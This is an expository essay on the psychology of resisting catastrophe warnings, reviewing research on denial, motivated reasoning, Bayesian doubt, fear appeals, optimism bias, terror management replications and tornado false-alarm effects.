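# Why people resist warnings of catastrophe: motivated reasoning, Covid, climate change and AI

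## What it means to resist a warning, and how motive differs from honest doubt

People resist a warning when they hear it but what they believe, feel, pay attention to or do changes little. Psychologists began testing frightening messages in experiments in 1953. Political scientists, economists and sociologists have since studied resistance to warnings about climate change, the Covid pandemic and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. These warnings concern catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, with human extinction as the extreme case.

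People may resist a warning because they do not want it to be true and so look for ways to dismiss it, or because they have weighed it and found it weak. The second group is perhaps right, since many warnings are wrong. The difference matters because people who are avoiding bad news need help facing it, while people who distrust the messenger need better evidence or a better messenger. However, both groups can give the same answers to a survey.

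### Four things a warning may fail to change

Suppose a town council writes to a woman that the river near her house may well flood this winter. She might say she doesn't believe it. She might believe it but feel no fear. She might feel afraid as she reads the letter but not mention flooding when a pollster asks what problems worry her. Or she might worry all winter and never buy a sandbag. Stated belief, felt fear, salience (how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or act on) and action are four separate levels of response, and a warning can succeed at one and fail at the next. People can also take precautions without believing a warning, as her neighbour might if his bank requires him to buy flood insurance.

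So we learn rather little about the other levels from a poll about belief. For example, most Democrats in the United States accept that humans cause climate change, but the political scientist Mary McGrath, in North by Northwestern's *Northwestern professors investigate political divide in climate change beliefs*, described the issue as "surprisingly far down the list" of what most people attend to in politics.

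The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, drew up a similar list from his work on how people respond to atrocities. He wrote that denial can concern cognition (not acknowledging the facts), emotion (not feeling disturbed), morality (not seeing a wrong or a responsibility) and action. His list doesn't include salience as a separate item, but one of his experiences shows why it should. In the early 1990s he helped to write a report for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem on allegations that interrogators tortured Palestinian detainees. Officials denied it, attacked the organisation, renamed the practice or defended it. The press covered the report heavily, and people discussed a subject that had been taboo. They later fell silent again, although they now knew about the torture, because it was no longer news.

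Cohen also sorted denials by their content. In literal denial, a person says that something did not happen or is not true. For example, a mother told by a social worker that her husband has abused their daughter insists that the girl made it up. In interpretive denial, a person accepts the facts but gives them a milder meaning, as a heavy drinker does when he calls himself a social drinker. In implicatory denial, a person accepts the facts and their usual meaning but refuses what would normally follow from them. Cohen's example is a passenger who sees a mugging on the underground, understands what is happening, and decides that it is somebody else's job to step in. Someone responding to a warning about an epidemic in these three ways might say "there is no new virus", "there is one, but it's just a bad cold" or "it's dangerous, and I'm still going to the wedding".

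Cohen did not treat every denial of these three kinds as a symptom. He pointed out that some denials are true and made in good faith, while others are lies. He was most interested in those in between, where a person half knows the truth. Even the passenger on the underground may be right not to step in, since it can be quite stupid to take on a mugger. Cohen also noticed that the term is paradoxical, because strictly speaking a person can be "in denial" only about something she knows at some level. Anyone who says that the public is in denial about a danger is therefore assuming that the public, at some level, knows the danger is real.

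That assumption is less reliable for warnings than for atrocities. A massacre leaves graves and witnesses, so a villager who lived beside the camp could have known about it. A predicted catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so people have only a probability to judge, and they can disagree about it without anyone deliberately ignoring the evidence.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The standard account of how wishes affect beliefs comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton. Kunda distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, and directional goals, where a person wants to arrive at a particular answer. She counted both as motives that affect reasoning, but the term "motivated reasoning" now usually means the directional kind. The desired conclusion need not be comforting. In the Cultural Cognition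 Project's *Key Insight*, for instance, the motive in disputes over climate change or gun control comes from people's ties to groups that share their values.

Accuracy goals do seem to change how people think. In one of the experiments Kunda reviewed, participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who expected to have to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to whatever evidence came first. The timing mattered. The expectation reduced bias only when participants learned of it before they saw the evidence; if they learned of it afterwards, it made no difference. Kunda concluded that the motive had altered how people took the information in, and that they were not just tidying up their answers for an audience. (Wanting to be right is no guarantee, though. In another experiment people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently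 because they were thinking harder about them.)

On her account, directional goals work through memory. People search for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and they don't notice that the search is lopsided. In experiments, people who were led to think that caffeine was bad for their health reported having drunk less of it lately than people who were told the opposite. People who were led to see introversion as desirable recalled their own introverted behaviour faster.

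But people have to find some support for what they want to believe. Kunda wrote that they believe it "only to the extent that reason permits". In the introversion research, mostly extraverted participants who heard that introverts succeed rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. In a 1959 experiment, people who had agreed to tell someone else that a dull task was enjoyable and exciting later rated it at 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. This was far less enthusiastic than what they had agreed to say, but higher than the rating of about −0.45 from people who had not been asked to say it.

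The woman by the river can't simply decide that the council is wrong, but she can remember the two winters when the same letter came and the river didn't flood, and forget the third. If her kitchen had flooded every time, she would have to accept the warning. This suggests that motive influences belief most where the record is thin or the terms are vague. Kunda cited a related finding that people are more inclined to think themselves above average on loosely defined traits than on precise ones. The record is very thin for a catastrophe that has never happened, so motive can lead people to dismiss the warning or to believe it.

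### Doubt without a motive

Kunda wrote partly in answer to critics in the 1970s, who had said that every supposed finding of wishful thinking could be explained without motive. People might draw the flattering conclusion because it looked more plausible given what they already believed. Her proposals about memory answered part of this objection, and a small calculation shows why they did not answer all of it.

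Ana and Ben have each heard of a possible new danger, and both give it a 1% chance of being real. This is their prior, the probability they assign before seeing any new evidence. Then the experts issue a warning. Ana thinks experts warn 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. Ben agrees about the 80%, but he thinks experts are easily alarmed and also warn 64% of the time when there is no danger.

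If 100 out of 10,000 dangers like this one are real, Ana expects experts to warn about 80 of the real ones and 1,980 of the imaginary ones. A warning would then be right 80 times in 2,060, so her belief should rise to about 3.9%. Ben expects experts to warn about the same 80 real dangers but 6,336 imaginary ones. A warning would then be right 80 times in 6,416, so his belief should rise to about 1.2%.

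The same sum is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ana's is 80/20 = 4 and Ben's is 80/64 = 1.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then takes one line:

*odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

Ana and Ben both start at odds of 1:99. Ana's odds rise to 4:99 and Ben's to 1.25:99. Someone who cannot tell an expert from a crank has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so their odds should not change.

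To an observer, Ben looks stubborn, because he heard a serious warning from qualified people and barely changed his mind. Yet he made no error in the arithmetic, and neither did Ana, who updated properly and still thinks there is a 96% chance that nothing is wrong. Carla trusts experts exactly as much as Ana does, but she started out thinking there was a 20% chance that something was wrong, so the same warning takes her to 50%. Ben and Carla could both have reached their conclusions without denial or panic.

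More warnings can widen the gap. If five experts reach their views independently and all warn, Ana should end up at about 91% and Ben at about 3%. If the five have all read the same paper, their warnings count for little more than one, and Ana would be wrong to go that high. Two people who disagree only about how experts behave can therefore reach very different conclusions without either having a motive to believe what they do.

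Ben may have got his 64% by going through the record and counting. Or he may have done what Kunda described, and recalled every false alarm he could think of while the accurate warnings didn't come to mind. His answer is 1.2% either way, so a motive can affect the likelihood ratio without a survey, or Ben himself, easily detecting it.

### Why many experiments cannot tell the two apart

Many experiments on politically motivated reasoning use one of two designs. In Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same research methods, but some hear that the study reached a conclusion their party likes and others that it reached one their party dislikes. In Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but the researcher varies which party endorses it. (A party cue is a signal from a political leader or party about what its supporters should believe.) If people judge the methods or the information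 more harshly in the unwelcome version, researchers usually infer that they were protecting their politics. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that both designs often fail to isolate this motive.

These designs violate an assumption that statisticians call excludability, which is that random assignment affects people's answers only through the thing under study, here the wish for a certain conclusion. Changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits with what the reader already thought, and the reader may trust a different endorser more or less.

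A man might be 80% sure that a local dam is safe. He thinks half of all dam studies are sound and always get the right answer, and that the other half give random answers. If a new study finds the dam safe, he should put the chance that the study is sound at about 62%. If a study with identical methods finds the dam unsafe, he should put it at about 29%. By the rules of probability, he should judge the second study less than half as likely to be sound as the first because of its result, even if he has no wish for the dam to be safe.

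Something similar holds for endorsements. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found that an endorsement from people's own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a good reason did. This could be motivated reasoning, but as they point out, people who sincerely think their party tends to back better policies would respond the same way, because to them an endorsement is information. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, give some support to this second explanation. In two large experiments, details about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting people to think harder did not. People seem to rely on their party partly because they know little else about the question.

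James Druckman and Mary McGrath made the corresponding argument about climate change in a 2019 review. They argued that the evidence researchers had attributed to directional motives fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. Directional motives may still be at work, but most of the studies would have come out the same way without them.

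### Designs that vary the motive alone

An experiment could distinguish motive from honest doubt by changing how much people want a conclusion while keeping their information and prior beliefs the same. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on this, but argues that nobody had yet run such an experiment cleanly.

Little and Nunnari single out a 2024 experiment by the economist Michael Thaler that tries to separate motive from honest doubt. Participants first gave their median guess on a factual question, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to fall above or below. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. Given that guess, they should have considered both messages equally likely whether or not the source was truthful. The likelihood ratio was therefore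 exactly 1, and the message should not have changed their trust in the source. But people tended to trust the source more when its message favoured what they wanted to believe. This is hard to explain by their priors, because the design cancels out the effect of those priors.

Real warnings don't arrive in this form, so Little and Nunnari used ordinary political arguments and varied whether people acquired a motive before or after reading them. Someone who follows Bayes' rule ends up with the same belief in either order, but a motive can only affect how a person reads what comes after it. (Timing matters for the same reason in Kunda's murder trial.) In one experiment, participants read arguments about real American ballot propositions and learned, either before or after the arguments, which party's politicians supported the measure. The order made no difference. In the other, participants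 had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap grew to nearly 12%. Order can matter for other reasons, such as people remembering the beginning and end of a list best, but then the party experiment should probably have shown an effect too.

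If this holds up, the people most prone to motivated reasoning about a danger may be those who argue about it in public, whether they warn of it or mock it. Little and Nunnari suggest something similar about politicians and activists, but call it speculative.

Other work also suggests that ordinary citizens are less biased than the gloomiest accounts claim. In *Bayesian or biased?*, researchers compared people's political beliefs after new evidence with what Bayes' rule would have given, and the more analytic thinkers came closer to that benchmark. Kunda's account might have led us to expect clever people to be more biased, since they are better at finding reasons. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research does not justify claims of pervasive or inevitable partisan bias. However, in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*,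 the philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) defends the older view that support for a party pushes people into biased beliefs.

The null results are also open to the fair objection that too little was at stake. In *The Fairest Test*, a researcher who had kept finding that even sceptics moved towards the evidence imagines his teachers replying that these were not beliefs worth defending. Few people worry much about a ballot proposition, so an experiment on one can't rule out wishful thinking about a warning that one's children may not grow old.

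All of these designs test only what happens during the session. If Ben spent ten years enjoying stories about foolish experts and skipping the others, he already has his 64% when he arrives at the laboratory. He then updates from it correctly, and the experimenter records him as an honest doubter.

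## Experiments on fear and wishful belief, 1953 to 2024

A warning of catastrophe frightens people, which gives them a motive not to believe it. Psychologists first studied this motive by alarming people and counting how many took the advice that followed. Later they tested whether people judge threatening evidence less accurately than harmless evidence.

### The dental lectures of 1953

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to change what people believe or do. *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953) reports the best-known early experiment on fear appeals. Janis and Feshbach prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene for high-school students, all with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice about cleaning teeth. In the strongest version, the speaker dwelt on pain and infection, told the students that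 this could happen to them, and showed photographs of diseased mouths. In the mildest version, he hardly mentioned such things. A fourth group heard a lecture about the human eye.

The strongest lecture worried the students most. But when the researchers asked a week later how they were cleaning their teeth, the net share who had moved towards the advice was 36% after the mildest lecture, 22% after the middle one, 8% after the strongest and 0% after the lecture on the eye.

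Janis and Feshbach attributed this to defensive avoidance, which means lowering one's fear by ignoring or disputing a threat instead of acting on it. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they described how people faced with an upsetting topic may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker and reject his arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest in it or playing down the threat. Janis and Terwilliger (1962) followed this up by showing 31 adults a mild or a strong message about smoking. They concluded that a message that arouses strong fear motivates people to develop resistance to it.

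The dental experiment is better evidence of a motive than many later studies, because every student who heard about teeth got the same facts. Still, the photographs might have made students trust the speaker less. That would be a reasonable response rather than a way of protecting themselves, since people who exaggerate often have a weak case.

The result also proved unreliable. According to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, researchers replicated it several times, although one team could not make Air Force recruits feel different degrees of fear about their teeth. But Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots with a very frightening message than with a moderate one, and Chester Insko's group also found that more fear was more persuasive. By the 1970s, psychologists needed to explain why fear sometimes persuaded people and sometimes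 put them off.

### Witte's model of danger and fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed what became the standard explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). It builds on Leventhal's idea that a frightened person has two separate problems, the danger and the fear, and can work on either.

According to Witte, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they never consider the advice. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear leads them to judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. Those who think they can protect themselves then try to control the danger, while those who think they can't try to control their fear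 by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever raised it.

The woman by the river, for example, will throw the council's letter away if she thinks the water can't reach her door. If she thinks it can, she'll read on anxiously to the part about sandbags. If she knows that sandbags kept her neighbour's kitchen dry and that her son can help carry them, she'll order some. But if she saw the water pour over her neighbour's sandbags last time, she is left with a fear she can't do anything about, and she might decide that the council always exaggerates.

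This could explain the results of the dental lectures, since brushing may have seemed a weak defence against what the photographs showed. ORAU, an American consortium of universities, warns in its guide to the model, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, that a frightening health message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

The model also gives a way to tell motivated disbelief from honest doubt. Whether sandbags work has no bearing on whether the river will flood, so if hearing about a better kind of sandbag makes the woman more willing to believe the flood forecast, fear had probably been affecting her judgement. If it only makes her more willing to buy sandbags, that is common sense, because protection is worth buying only if it works.

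### What the combined experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested these ideas together by combining 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who received a more frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. The analysis pooled whichever measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each study had used.

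Fear appeals worked on average, with an effect of d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals within the groups vary. A d of 0.29 means that the typical person who got the frightening message followed its advice more closely than about 61% of those who did not get it. The effect is modest, but its range of uncertainty, from 0.22 to 0.35, is well above zero.

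Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they assured people that the remedy worked or that they could manage it, and 0.21 when they didn't. So assurances of efficacy made a difference, as Witte had argued, but fear appeals did some good without them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals didn't reliably make things worse for any type of message, advice or audience they had coded.

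Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested Janis and Feshbach's claim that strong fear does worse than moderate fear. The test required studies with at least three levels of fear, because one researcher's "moderate" could be another's "low", and only 21 samples qualified. The difference between strong and moderate messages was close to zero (−0.05), but the uncertainty ran from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that extra fear probably stops helping after a certain point but does not start to hurt. For the 14 samples about dental hygiene, the topic of Janis and Feshbach's study, the overall effect of fear was only 0.06 and could easily have been zero.

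The individual samples show why researchers had disagreed for so long. One study tested messages urging people with bulimia to seek help, in two samples of just 22 people each. The effect was −0.60 with a low-efficacy message and 1.40 with a high-efficacy one. On its own, this study would strongly suggest that fear without a remedy backfires, but the pattern of outright harm disappears in the larger collection.

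This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that frightened people usually shut down. It tells us less about motive, because most of the studies measured whether people accepted or followed advice, and people have good reason to follow advice more readily when they hear that it works. Witte's model predicts a gap like the one between 0.43 and 0.21, but we would also expect one if nobody ever engaged in defensive avoidance. Researchers also did not randomly assign efficacy statements in every study, so the messages that included them may have been better in other ways.

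There is some direct evidence of avoidance. Witte and Allen's earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that frightening messages produced both protective action and defensive responses such as avoidance. The average effect can be positive even when some people stop listening. Laboratory studies probably miss some of that avoidance, because participants have agreed to read a message they could have skipped at home.

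There is also less evidence that frightening messages change behaviour than that they change attitudes. Messages that stressed only how severe a harm would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed the person's own risk did change behaviour. People who warn of catastrophes can usually describe how severe the harm would be, but may find it much harder to tell a particular listener how likely she is to be harmed. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 had measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one the frightening message made no difference.

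Only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. The average participant was about 23 years old, and most of the messages were about personal health. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. Smokers can quit and drivers can put on a seat belt, but someone who reads about a danger to all of humanity may have no comparable remedy.

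### Unrealistic optimism

People can also accept that a warning is true but assume that it applies to somebody else. Neil Weinstein's 1980 paper, *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, made this a standard topic in psychology. Unrealistic optimism means rating one's own chance of harm below what the evidence supports. Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones, which cannot be true of a whole class.

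Weinstein suspected that some of this optimism had little to do with wishes. A student who thinks about her chance of a heart attack will recall that she runs and doesn't smoke, without considering that many of her classmates do the same. In a second study, he had students list the factors that affected their own chances and showed these lists to other students. Those who read the lists became less optimistic about themselves, but some bias remained. The part of the bias that the lists removed came from a lack of information.

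In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised the more damaging objection that a group can look too optimistic even when every member is right. Suppose that a disease strikes 5 students in 100, and that all of them know whether they will get it. The average risk is 5%. Ninety-five students correctly report that their risk is a little below average, say −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The other five correctly report that theirs is far above average, at +3. The average answer is (−95 + 15)/100 = −0.8, so the class looks too optimistic. Real students know less about their futures, but they do know something, and the distortion grows as the harm gets rarer. Since catastrophes are rare, such comparisons are poor evidence that people are deceiving themselves about them.

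### Unwelcome results and unequal scrutiny

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tried to observe the process in a 1992 paper, *Motivated Skepticism*. They told students about an enzyme deficiency that could lead to pancreatic disease, and had them test their own saliva with a strip of yellow paper. They told some students that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The strip always stayed yellow, so both groups saw the same result, but it indicated the deficiency to the first group and good health to the second.

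Students for whom yellow meant bad news waited longer to accept that the test had finished than those for whom it meant good news. They were also more likely to test themselves again, rated the test as less accurate, and thought of more things in their recent lives, such as an unusual diet or a bad night's sleep, that might have affected the result. Ditto and Lopez argued that people examine an unwelcome conclusion more closely rather than simply refusing it, and so need more evidence before they accept it.

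This resembles Kunda's proposal about lopsided searches of memory, but it has the same flaw as the experiments that Tappin and colleagues criticised. A student who feels well has good reason to think she is healthy, so a result that suggests otherwise is surprising as well as unwelcome. A doctor with no stake in the answer might also repeat a surprising test. Bad news tends to be unexpected for anyone who has been doing all right so far, and most people who hear a warning of catastrophe have never lived through one.

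### Good news, bad news and a statistical dispute

A 2011 experiment by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan seemed to offer more direct evidence of motive. They asked 19 people in a brain scanner how likely they were to experience each of 80 unpleasant events, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each answer they showed the average risk for people in similar circumstances, and later they asked for the estimates again. Someone who had put her risk of cancer at 40% and then saw an average of 30% tended to lower her estimate considerably, while someone who had said 10% and saw the same average tended to raise hers by much less. The researchers concluded that people take in good news more fully than bad. They also reported that activity in parts of the frontal brain tracked unexpectedly bad news less closely in the more optimistic participants.

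If this is right, it would explain how people can hear repeated warnings and stay cheerful. But Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that the pattern was a statistical artefact. Their objection concerns what counts as bad news.

Suppose Dora thinks 20% of people like her get a certain illness. She puts her own risk at 10%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true average is 15%. The researchers classify this as bad news because it is higher than her own 10%. But it is good news to Dora, because the illness is less common than she thought. If her family history still counts for as much as before, Bayes' rule lowers her risk to about 7%. The researchers would record that Dora received bad news and moved the wrong way, although she made no mistake. The opposite error can occur with people who think their risk is above average, but there are fewer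 of them, so the errors don't cancel out.

Shah and colleagues simulated people who updated without bias and found that the usual analysis could still make them look optimistic. They then ran five experiments, compared the answers with Bayes' rule, and found no sign of an optimistic bias. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the critics' experiments were flawed. They said the bias survived several other analyses of the data, also appeared for pleasant events, and did not appear in properly simulated unbiased people. In 2022 Jason Burton, with Harris, Shah and Hahn, reported the same lopsided updating for neutral events, where there was no good or bad news to prefer.

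The result for neutral events seems the most telling, because if the method finds optimism even about these, it can't show that wishes are responsible. Sharot may still be right about people, but her design doesn't separate the effect of wishes from the effect of the arithmetic.

### Electric shocks and wishful thinking

An experiment can avoid this problem by varying what people want to be true. Sharot's did not do this, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that did, with 1,714 people.

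In the first, 60 people came to a laboratory in Amsterdam and set an electric shock to a strength they rated between 7 and 9 on a 10-point pain scale. They then watched a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt would bring a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. The other tilt was safe. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and they could win money by being right, so they had a practical reason to report what they saw.

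The researchers kept switching which tilt signalled a possible shock, so a left-leaning pattern was the same image, and just as likely to appear, whether it was safe or dangerous. Only the participant's reason to dislike it changed. People identified the pattern correctly 72.3% of the time when it was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous.

Three further experiments, run online, replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gaps in accuracy were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. If the two kinds appeared equally often, people reported the safe pattern about 54% of the time instead of the correct 50%. This bias is small in any single judgement, but it appeared in every experiment.

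Engelmann and colleagues had set out what they expected in a simple model. In the model, a person chooses a belief by weighing the comfort of optimism against the cost of being wrong and the difficulty of fooling herself. The size of the bias is then

*W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)*

Here *q* is the chance of a shock if the dangerous pattern appeared, *Z* is how unpleasant the shock would be, and *σ* is how much the person suffers from dread. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *λ* is how hard it is for people to believe something other than what they saw. *λ* increases as the image gets clearer. The bias should therefore grow with the threat and shrink with larger prizes and clearer evidence.

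Clearer evidence shrank the gap in all four experiments. In the first, the gap was about 2.5 points for patches with an easy or medium tilt and about 8 points for the hardest ones. Larger prizes mostly didn't shrink it, even though the larger prize in the online experiments was up to 200 times the smaller one. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 made no reliable difference to people facing shocks. With more money at stake, people took longer to answer and said that they concentrated harder, but the patch had already vanished, so they couldn't look at it any longer.

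In the last of the four experiments, participants saw 100 dots and had up to 40 seconds to say whether more were red or blue, so they had time to count. Those who sometimes counted showed less bias when the prize was larger. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed hardly any bias, though they had chosen to count and so may have differed from the others to begin with. Money seems to reduce bias only when it leads people to collect better evidence.

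A larger threat made little difference either. People reported more anxiety about losing £5 than about losing 10p, but the bias rose by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Engelmann and colleagues therefore revised their model, and now suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. This is close to Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can find support for it.

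Other explanations fit the results less well. Participants did not do clearly worse overall under threat than in trials without it, as they should have if fear had simply muddled them. The bias also does not seem to come from a belief that their answers caused the losses, because the 81% who correctly said afterwards that their answers had no such effect showed nearly the same bias as the rest.

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of its 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good one did. Both groups could take home the same amounts. Those facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points towards the comforting answer, while those hoping for gains showed a bias of about 5 points away from it. This suggests that dread matters more than hope, which may explain why earlier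 economists, who had mostly offered people prizes, found so little wishful thinking.

Most people leaned towards the comforting answer, but some consistently leaned towards the threatening one. People who said they expected the worst to avoid disappointment tended to show less wishful thinking. The same design can therefore also identify motivated pessimists, who might be too quick to believe a warning.

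In the University of Amsterdam's press release, *Making the future too bright* (2024), the researchers extend their finding to climate change, financial markets and people who put off seeing a doctor. The experiments support one part of this claim, that uncertain evidence leaves more room for comforting beliefs. But participants judged images for a few seconds and could do nothing to prevent the shock. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether people would judge the images more accurately if they could pay to avert it. That test would return to Witte's question about efficacy, this time with a measure of belief that doesn't depend on whether the remedy is worth buying.

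### Reminders of death

Proponents of terror management theory argue that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to a worldview, such as a religion or a national identity, that makes their lives feel meaningful. They predict that reminders of death will make people defend that worldview more strongly. If they are right, someone warned that humanity may die out might rally to her country or party, and reject the warning if it conflicts with what her side believes.

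In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues subtly reminded American participants of their own deaths. According to Howard, Alvarez and colleagues, these participants then preferred people with pro-American opinions to people with anti-American ones more strongly than other participants did. Hundreds of similar studies followed, and a 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at about 0.8, nearly three times the effect of fear appeals.

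In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tried to repeat the 1994 finding in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. Only some of the laboratories had help from the original researchers, so that the team could test whether such help makes a replication more likely to succeed. They could not reproduce the effect with or without help, so that question went unanswered. Their overall estimate of the effect was 0.07, with a range from −0.03 to 0.17.

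Defenders of the theory objected that the team had included laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect reappeared in some analyses without them. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, then reanalysed the data under many choices about which studies and participants to include, and most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, which also failed to find that thoughts of death made people more patriotic. However, a psychologist who has argued against the theory for three decades says that his laboratory has found the effect more than a dozen times.

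Researchers have had more success replicating the finding that reminders of death make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed it in *Registered Replication Report*, with 22 laboratories and 3,447 participants. The effect was strongest when they measured it immediately. This is a problem for terror management theorists, who generally expect people to defend their worldview after a delay, once they are no longer consciously thinking about death.

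Fear appeals provide a separate test of the theory, since 89 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected used messages that mentioned death. According to the theory, mentioning death makes people cling to whatever supports their self-esteem, so a message urging them to give up tanning, for instance, should work less well if it mentions death. The averages were in that direction, at −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and 0.48 for those that didn't, but only six samples were in the second group and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable support for this prediction, or for the idea that messages mentioning death work better after a delay.

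## What false alarms and near misses teach people, 1984 to 2019

People who hear a warning of disaster have usually heard others before, and they remember how some of them turned out. If those warnings proved false, people may respond less to the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable. The farmers stop coming because the boy has misled them, and we can explain this without supposing that they want there to be no wolf.

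The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made false alarms a research subject of their own in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again to see whether they were less afraid. He argued that a person who makes a threat loses some credibility when it is cancelled. According to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, many people who work in weather safety came to believe that false alarms affect the public in the same way. Tornado forecasters have particular reason to worry, because about three quarters of their warnings in the United States are false alarms.

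### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for the effect in American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where this ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

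This would be a large effect, but casualty figures don't show what people did when the siren sounded. Trainor and his colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone in the weeks after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. In counties with more false alarms, fewer people had taken any protective action. They estimated that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of acting by about 18%.

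People didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had lived through. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although in most of the counties more than half of the warnings were false alarms. The actual share of false alarms did not predict people's perceptions of it once the researchers allowed for other factors, and those perceptions did not predict whether people acted. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, while 35% described one that had no good basis, and a few of these thought that forecasters lied.

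Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used a larger sample and also found that people didn't know how often warnings were false, but they didn't find that false alarms made people less likely to respond. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and compared the answers with five years of county records. On average, people thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the true figure was about 87%. About 30% lived in counties where every warning had been false. People's estimates had almost no correlation with the true rate, and the true rate didn't predict whether they said they had taken action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice more of them.

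The researchers also asked how people feel when a tornado does not arrive. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions the next time, though 38% said they would second-guess the next warning.

The two surveys conflict on the main question, and neither settles it. Only 11% of the households that Trainor's team tried to reach took part, but those people described something they had done within the past month. Lim's participants had to think back further, and they came from a region where false alarms are so common that there was less variation to learn from. If Trainor's result holds, people may learn from false alarms without keeping count. Someone who has sheltered in her cellar for nothing three times might hesitate the fourth time and still be unable to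 estimate what percentage of warnings are false alarms.

Hurricanes provide even weaker evidence for the cry-wolf effect. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast soon afterwards. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again.

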